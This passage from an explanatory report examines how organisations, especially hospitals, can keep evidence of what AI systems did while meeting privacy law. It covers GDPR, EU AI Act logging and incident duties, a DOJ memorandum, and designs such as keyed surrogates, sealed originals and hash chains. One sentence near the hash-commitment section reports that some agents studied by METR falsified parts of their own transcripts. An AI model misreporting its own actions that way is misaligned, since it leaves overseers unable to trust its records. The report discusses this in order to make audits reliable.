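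Zero data retention comes from contracts, not from a statute. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) defines it as an arrangement under which a model provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider and service. The contract limits what the provider keeps but doesn't stop the customer from keeping its own copy.

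### When redacted text is still personal data

The GDPR's principles apply only to personal data, so an organisation needs to know whether its redacted prompts are still personal data. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question in *EDPS v SRB* on September 4, 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular for comments after the bank failed. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the list linking codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, and the Court of Justice then set aside that court's judgment.

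The Court decided three points that matter for redacted prompts:

- A person's opinion is information about that person, because it expresses their thinking.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. The coded comments were personal data for the SRB, which could link them to names, but might not be for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify the writers.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the organisation collecting the data can do. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could identify nobody.

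The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that law's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's. Redaction therefore doesn't excuse a hospital from telling patients that a cloud company receives their text.

The second point is harder to apply because new technology, such as agents that can search the web, changes which ways of identifying someone are realistic.

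The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines take the same holder-based approach, apart from their stricter rule for contractors. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a holder-based test into the GDPR itself, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package's AI part became law in July 2026, but its official text amends the AI Act and two other regulations, not the GDPR.

### What the EU AI Act requires in a log

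The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. They differ between a system's provider, which develops it or puts it into service under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, while one that builds its own tool around a cloud model may be both provider and deployer.

According to the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant for three purposes:

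- spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The article doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or memory. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The duty to log inputs doesn't cover searches that found no match, so it wouldn't help an investigator find a face that the system missed.

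For other systems, suppose one hospital logs the time of each request, the model version and any error codes, while another also logs the full prompt and answer. Both logs record events, but if the model mistakenly put Marian Tolley's blood test before her first dose, only the second log could reveal it. A regulator could argue that the first hospital's log fails to identify risky situations, but the legal text doesn't settle this.

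Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless provided otherwise in other law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. FireTail, a security vendor, reads "automatic" strictly in *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), so that logs a person has to trigger or export don't count. The company has an interest in a strict reading, but this one fits the wording.

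None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, have until December 2, 2027. AI in regulated products, including medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. Cooley also lists August 2, 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could affect public hospitals.

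Many hospital uses may fall outside these rules. The Act lists software that triages emergency patients as high-risk, and software that assesses a patient's anaesthetic risk may well be a medical device. But a tool that only drafts discharge reports for a doctor to check could be neither high-risk nor a medical device.

### What incident reports must contain

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider normally has 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 after a widespread infringement or serious disruption to critical infrastructure, according to the certification company AI CERTs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one aim as creating an early warning system that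 lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

The article also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would help preserve the model for replay, but it would not preserve a prompt that nobody logged.

Medical devices have their own incident-reporting rules, so for them Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If the software that gave the bad advice about lisinopril is a medical device, its manufacturer would report the injury under device law.

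It is unclear whether Article 73 already applies, but it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission originally planned for August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the July changes postponed the sections that classify high-risk systems and set out their requirements. It does not list the chapter containing Article 73 among the postponed parts. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission had also not published its final guidance when the forum wrote the timeline.

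Companies such as OpenAI that develop the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Hospitals that use these models do not have this duty.

American states have so far concentrated on developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

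California's definition is narrow. It covers, for example, injuries caused by a developer losing control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A wrong answer that sends one patient to hospital almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

| Duty | Who must comply | What they must record or report |
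|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk, substantial modifications and monitoring |
| AI Act, Article 12, remote biometric identification | Providers of these systems | Times of use, database searched, inputs that led to matches, people who verified results |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The logs above, for at least six months |
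| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model |

A developer could fill in the four items in California's report without having kept any prompts. The report is useful because the state can learn from it that something happened, but the state would need other records to find out why.

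### The Justice Department's memorandum

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". Robinson reports that under the memorandum, signed by Attorney General Todd Blanche, prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and what people did, including their instructions, decisions and warnings.

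The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice prosecutors should examine. They should ask whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. The memorandum also suggests asking whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began. The question about reconstructing an agent's actions would be hard to answer without a record of tool calls, so the memorandum comes closer than the AI Act to calling for one.

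The DOJ guidance on corporate use of AI "creates no new legal obligations" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*) and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible compliance programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. Companies still have a practical reason to keep records, because without them they may find it hard to prove during an investigation that their controls worked.

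For hospitals, this is more likely to matter for billing than for bad medical advice. A footnote in the memorandum mentions the False Claims Act, which the government often uses against hospitals that overcharge Medicare. If an agent chose the billing codes, prosecutors would want to know what the hospital told it to do and which parts of each patient's record it read. Redacting diagnoses or treatment dates from the agent's log would remove the evidence that the codes were right.

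Robinson notes that it is still unclear how prosecutors will treat retention choices that companies made to comply with privacy laws. A hospital that has its own log should be in a much better position than one that has only its provider's promise to store nothing.

The federal government has looser rules for its own prompts. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, as Graham (2026) reported in August in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Whether the material is a record depends on how the agency uses it, for example whether the agency relies on it for a decision. Even a prompt that is a record may be "transitory", which means the agency can destroy it when it is no longer needed. Ramzanali and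 Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

### Testing the conflict on a hospital

Suppose a European hospital replaces patients' names with numbered placeholders on its own server and sends the text to a cloud model whose provider stores nothing. The hospital then restores the names in the model's answer, and a doctor checks it. Assume the system is high-risk and the logging rules already apply.

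The hospital can comply with every duty at once. It meets the minimisation principle by removing the names and keeping the dates the model needs. The cloud company has no logs under its control, so the six-month duty falls on the hospital and on any separate company that counts as the system's provider. The hospital's server already handles each prompt and answer, so it can log them along with the time and the model version.

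That log is personal data, because the hospital holds the key table. The GDPR allows the hospital to process data to meet a legal obligation, and the right to erasure doesn't cover data the hospital is legally required to keep. The exception in Article 19 for data protection law could shorten the six-month period if a specific rule required earlier deletion. The general storage principle probably doesn't shorten it, because the hospital needs the log for as long as the law requires the hospital to keep it.

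If the hospital also kept no log, it would violate the AI Act. The GDPR would be a weak defense because it doesn't require the hospital to delete everything immediately.

A similar American hospital could also meet both duties. HIPAA's Security Rule requires it to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, but doesn't specifically mention prompts. The minimum-necessary rule limits who may read a log and how much of it they may read, but doesn't forbid keeping one. A local log would help the hospital answer the Justice Department's questions about zero data retention.

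But either hospital could comply and still be unable to investigate Marian Tolley's case. It might log only times and error codes, or it might log the redacted prompt but discard the key table after each request, so nobody could tell which entry was hers. Or it might delete the log after exactly six months. If a wrong answer let her kidneys deteriorate slowly, a doctor might not suspect the model until the log was gone. Her medical record would probably still contain the original letter and the signed reply, but perhaps not the text the model read.

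Zero data retention also makes it harder to detect mistakes that recur across hospitals, because each hospital's log covers only its own cases. Suppose the model makes the same mistake once at each of 50 hospitals. Each hospital sees one strange answer and may blame the doctor who wrote the letter. The provider could have noticed all 50 if it had stored them. Instead, it would have to rely on hospitals to report their cases, and so would an authority looking for the harmful patterns that incident reporting is meant to reveal.

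## Ways to keep evidence while limiting exposure

An organisation can redact its prompts and still investigate a mistake, but only if it plans for this before the mistake happens. Designs differ in how well they let an investigator answer four questions: what the model read, where the fault lay, who else it affected and whether a replay is possible.

### Keyed surrogates and who holds the key

A key table is an obvious target for thieves, because it lists every patient next to their false name. TIDE 2.0, the Stanford system, doesn't have one. It computes each surrogate from the original value, a secret key and a salt, which is a long random number. The software handles each type of identifier differently:

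- For names, the key picks a false name from a fixed list of 2,276 entries.
- For record numbers, it uses format-preserving encryption.
- For dates, it sets one offset per patient, between 3 and 180 days in either direction.

Suppose Marian Tolley complains about her treatment, and the clinic's log lists her only under the surrogate name Joyce Amery. An investigator sends "Marian Tolley" to the key holder, who computes "Joyce Amery" and sends it back. The investigator can then find the log entry without showing the key holder the log. Recovering a real name from a surrogate is harder, because nobody can decrypt a surrogate name. To identify Joyce Amery, the key holder has to decrypt a record number in the same entry or try every name on the clinic's patient list.

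Posada and colleagues keep a separate key for each study inside the hospital. Giving the keys to a separate party would extend their design, but the redactor needs the key whenever it runs, so the key holder must either run the redactor or answer a request for every identifier. A hospital's records office could probably do this more easily than an outside trustee. The hospital could also have different people hold the key and the salt, since TIDE needs both. But TIDE can derive the key from the study's name, which the person holding the salt might guess, so both should be random.

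If TIDE runs before the model, the log contains what the model read, and investigators can replay it. The key holder can help them trace other patients. It is harder to show whether redaction caused the fault. TIDE normally preserves the fourteen-day gap in the referral letter, but if it mistook a drug name for a surname, investigators could prove the mistake only with the original letter.

Different people can also receive the same surrogate, so an investigator could count two patients as one. A test with 20,000 different names produced 3.3% fewer surrogates than names, and more than a third of numbers with three to five digits shared a surrogate with another number.

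A leaked key is more serious, because anyone who has it can test guesses against every log that used it. Changing the key doesn't protect copies already released. The change also gives every patient a new surrogate, so the clinic must keep the old key to follow a patient across it. Even without the key, somebody who knows the true date of one blood test can work out the offset and recover every other date that the software shifted for that patient.

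### Sealing the original until something goes wrong

Another option is to keep the original but make it hard to open:

1. Before redacting a prompt, the software encrypts the original with a new key used only for that record.
2. It locks that key so that only a custodian outside the team running the model can open it.
3. After an incident, an investigator asks for a specific record and gives a reason.
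4. Two people approve the request, the custodian unlocks that one record, and the system logs who opened it and why.

If the clinic encrypts each record with a separate key, decrypting Mrs. Tolley's letter doesn't expose anyone else's. The clinic can also erase a record, including its backups, by destroying every copy of its key.

This design can answer all four questions if the log also holds the redacted text that the model read. If the drug comes before the test in the original but after it in the redacted version, an investigator knows that the redactor reversed them. The main weakness is that nobody can search sealed text for other patients without opening it, so the clinic would want keyed surrogates in the ordinary log to show which records to open. The design also fails if the custodian loses the keys or approves every request without checking.

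Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then discarding it isn't enough. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model, but many customers in regulated industries found that difficult to accept. Under a new scheme, customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the scheme reached public beta in November and the warnings contain neither prompts nor responses.

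OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer can choose to share the conversation to appeal or to help an investigation.

Both schemes preserve originals that might otherwise be lost under zero data retention, and the customer decides who reads them. This suits a hospital that suspects the model made an error, but if the hospital is under suspicion, it holds the evidence against itself, and a regulator needs the legal power to demand it. The scans look for dangers such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials, so they probably wouldn't flag a wrong answer about lisinopril, even if 50 hospitals received it.

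Software normally has to decrypt text to analyse it, so customers must trust whoever runs the scanner. Secure hardware can reduce the need for this trust by running the software in an isolated area that the machine's operator can't look into, and by giving outsiders proof of which program is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such technology gives stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. *OpenPcc* (2026) points out that Google's system of this kind is also hard to verify because its code is closed.

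### Proving that nobody changed a record

An investigator who opens a sealed letter also needs to know that nobody has edited it, which a hash commitment can show. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Changing one letter gives a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string.

The clinic hashes each record when storing it and sends the hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. If the clinic later has to produce the record, the auditor hashes it again. A match shows that the record hasn't changed since the clinic sent the hash.

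A plain hash can reveal what it is meant to hide. A nine-digit Social Security number has only a billion possible values, so if the clinic hashes a patient's number, a computer that tries ten million values a second will find it within 100 seconds. The same attack works on a redacted letter if the hash of the original is public. If only two dates are missing and both fall in a known year, there are 365², or 133,225, combinations to try.

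The solution is to add a long random salt $r$ to the record $m$ before hashing:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two strings. The clinic gives the auditor $c$ and keeps $r$ secret until it opens the record. Storing $r$ next to $c$, as websites often do with a password's salt and hash, wouldn't help here because an attacker who knew $r$ would still have only a billion numbers to try.

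A standard method called HMAC uses a secret key instead of a salt. TIDE uses it for its date offsets. With one key, the same number always gives the same result, so an investigator can match a patient's records without seeing the number. But checking a record requires the key, and anyone with the key can test guesses about all the other records. Using a fresh salt for each record avoids this, so it is better for proving that a record is genuine.

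The clinic could still leave out an embarrassing record altogether. To prevent this, it can include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

Removing an entry now breaks the chain. The auditor must regularly receive the latest $h_i$, or the clinic could rebuild the chain without that entry. If privacy law requires the clinic to delete a letter, it can destroy the letter and its salt but keep $c_i$. An auditor would then see that a record had existed but not what it contained.

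Commitments also allow partial disclosure. If the clinic commits to the name, each date and the remaining text separately, it can give a lawyer the dates and their salts. The lawyer can then check that the dates match the commitments without learning the name.

Commitments alone are not enough to answer any of the four questions. They make the answer to the first more trustworthy, but only by showing that the record hasn't changed since it was hashed. Some of the agents METR studied had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If those transcripts had been hashed afterwards, the hashes would have matched the false versions.

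### Deciding who can read what

Most people who work with logs don't need the originals, so an organisation can give different readers different versions.

| Reader | What they get | What they usually can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Redacted logs | Whether redaction caused a fault |
| Auditors and investigators | Redacted logs, plus selected originals | Questions outside their agreed scope |
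| The public | Findings, counts and paraphrased examples | Whether the findings are right |

The system fails if the company under investigation chooses which originals the auditor may open, so it's better to let the auditor pick some at random. If redaction removed something important from 1% of entries, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the affected entries.

Auditors can read the originals inside a secure environment, like those some hospitals use for research, and run any searches or replays there. Someone checks their notes for personal details before the notes leave. Auditors can answer all four questions this way if they can also run the model, which METR's researchers mostly couldn't do.

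A secure environment can't make auditors forget what they have read, and a company could use the final check to remove embarrassing findings. A contract can limit the company's grounds for removing them. When Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude in 2026, its agreements restricted its review to user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that could help people break its rules, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). "Confidential information" could still cover a lot in an investigation of a serious accident.

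Routine access by large numbers of people is much riskier. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The summary sometimes includes indirect identifiers, such as where the person may live and what they have used the chatbot for.

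OpenAI filters the conversations with its Privacy Filter model. OpenAI warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers. In Burkin's test on hospital notes, the model found about a third of the identifiers, which suggests that this is a real problem, although chats differ from hospital notes and OpenAI may use other settings.

Even a much better filter would leave many leaks at this scale. If 300 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, and 1% of those conversations still contained something identifying, there would be 300 exposures a day. The contractors' work has benefits, such as making ChatGPT less sycophantic, but an incident investigation rarely needs so many readers. Users may not expect human readers. Constantin reports that OpenAI didn't answer when asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after Cox's article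 came out.

### Studying patterns without reading conversations

Some questions don't require anyone to read individual conversations. Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe, is Anthropic's system for finding patterns in how people use Claude:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
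2. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and short summary for each group.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.

Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It has also found abuse that nobody could have seen in a single conversation, including a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

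The three outside groups each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. They saw only categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic (2026) admits that errors are "hard to catch" because nobody can read the underlying conversations. It withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading categories. Anthropic also warns in the appendix that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if asked to name one. An investigator who asked "What mistake did the model make?" would therefore get alarming but mostly useless results.

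Summaries, almost by design, leave out what an overseer needs to investigate a single incident. Suppose Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations. If the model misread the dates in 30 letters, the summary would omit that group. If it misread them in 400, the summary might show the pattern, but not whether Mrs. Tolley's letter was among them, what the model read, or whether the letter itself was wrong. A hospital's conversations might not be included at all, since the 2026 studies excluded business customers.

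Clio's privacy protections also have no mathematical guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats. Anthropic considers attacks of this kind impractical against the real system. Outside testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the published summaries and couldn't.

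Newer systems use differential privacy to provide a privacy guarantee. *Urania* (2025) outputs only keywords that several conversations share. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), software produces a noisy statistical summary of the records, and the language model only puts that summary into words.

The guarantee makes these systems even less useful for investigating a single incident. With the privacy setting $\epsilon$ at 1 for each conversation, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. An investigator who starts 50% sure that a particular faulty conversation is in the data can therefore end up at most 73% sure after reading the summary. A smaller $\epsilon$, which gives stronger privacy, lowers that limit.

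### Leaving the model's input alone

Giving the model the original text avoids the errors that redaction causes. An organisation can do this by running the model on its own machines, or by using a cloud model and masking only the logs.

| | Local model with full logs | Cloud model with masked logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the original | The organisation's own staff and systems | The provider as well |
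| What a stolen log reveals | Everything | Whatever the masking missed or left in |
| What investigators can see | Exactly what the model read | Part of what the model read |
| Can they replay the run? | Yes, if they kept the model and its settings | Only with another copy of the prompt |

The local design is much better for investigators. A hospital can keep the exact model it used and run it again years later, while a cloud provider may have retired its version. The hospital can also answer all four questions from its own logs. It has to secure those logs, but it can reduce the risk by sealing the originals and giving most staff a redacted copy. Local models also need expensive hardware and may be less capable than the best cloud models. If the model is an agent that searches the web, its searches can send patients' details outside the hospital.

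With masked logs, investigators may be unable to tell whether an error came from the letter or the model, as with Dr. Pryce's possible typing error. If the provider stores nothing and the clinic masks its only log, nobody has the text the model received. The clinic can prevent this by sealing an unmasked copy of each prompt before masking the log.

### What to record about the redaction

Whichever design an organisation uses, it should keep a record of what the redactor did to each prompt:

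- the name and version of the redaction tool, and of any model it used
- the rules, word lists, prompts and settings in force
- whether redaction happened before the model, before storage or before disclosure
- the position and type of each item removed, and how the software replaced it
- which key it used, identified by a label
- a salted commitment to the original

In Mrs. Tolley's case, this record would show that the software had replaced each date with a separately chosen surrogate. An investigator would suspect the redactor at once, and could ask the custodian to open one letter to confirm the suspicion. The clinic could then list every other letter that the same version had processed with those settings. The record would also expose some false positives. For example, if the software labelled the word after "I started her on" as a person, it had probably removed the name of a drug.

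TIDE keeps some evidence of what it redacts by saving the position and type of each item it finds before changing the text. Anthropic told its outside researchers which groups it had altered or removed and why. It also published the totals, which ranged from 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups it reviewed in each study, so readers can judge roughly how much is missing.

The record itself can leak information. If it shows that a name occupied 13 characters of the original letter, anyone with the clinic's patient list can rule out most of the names on it. The ordinary log should therefore give positions in the redacted text, and the clinic should keep the original positions with the sealed copy. The record lists only what the software found, so someone still has to check a sample of the redacted text for identifiers it missed.
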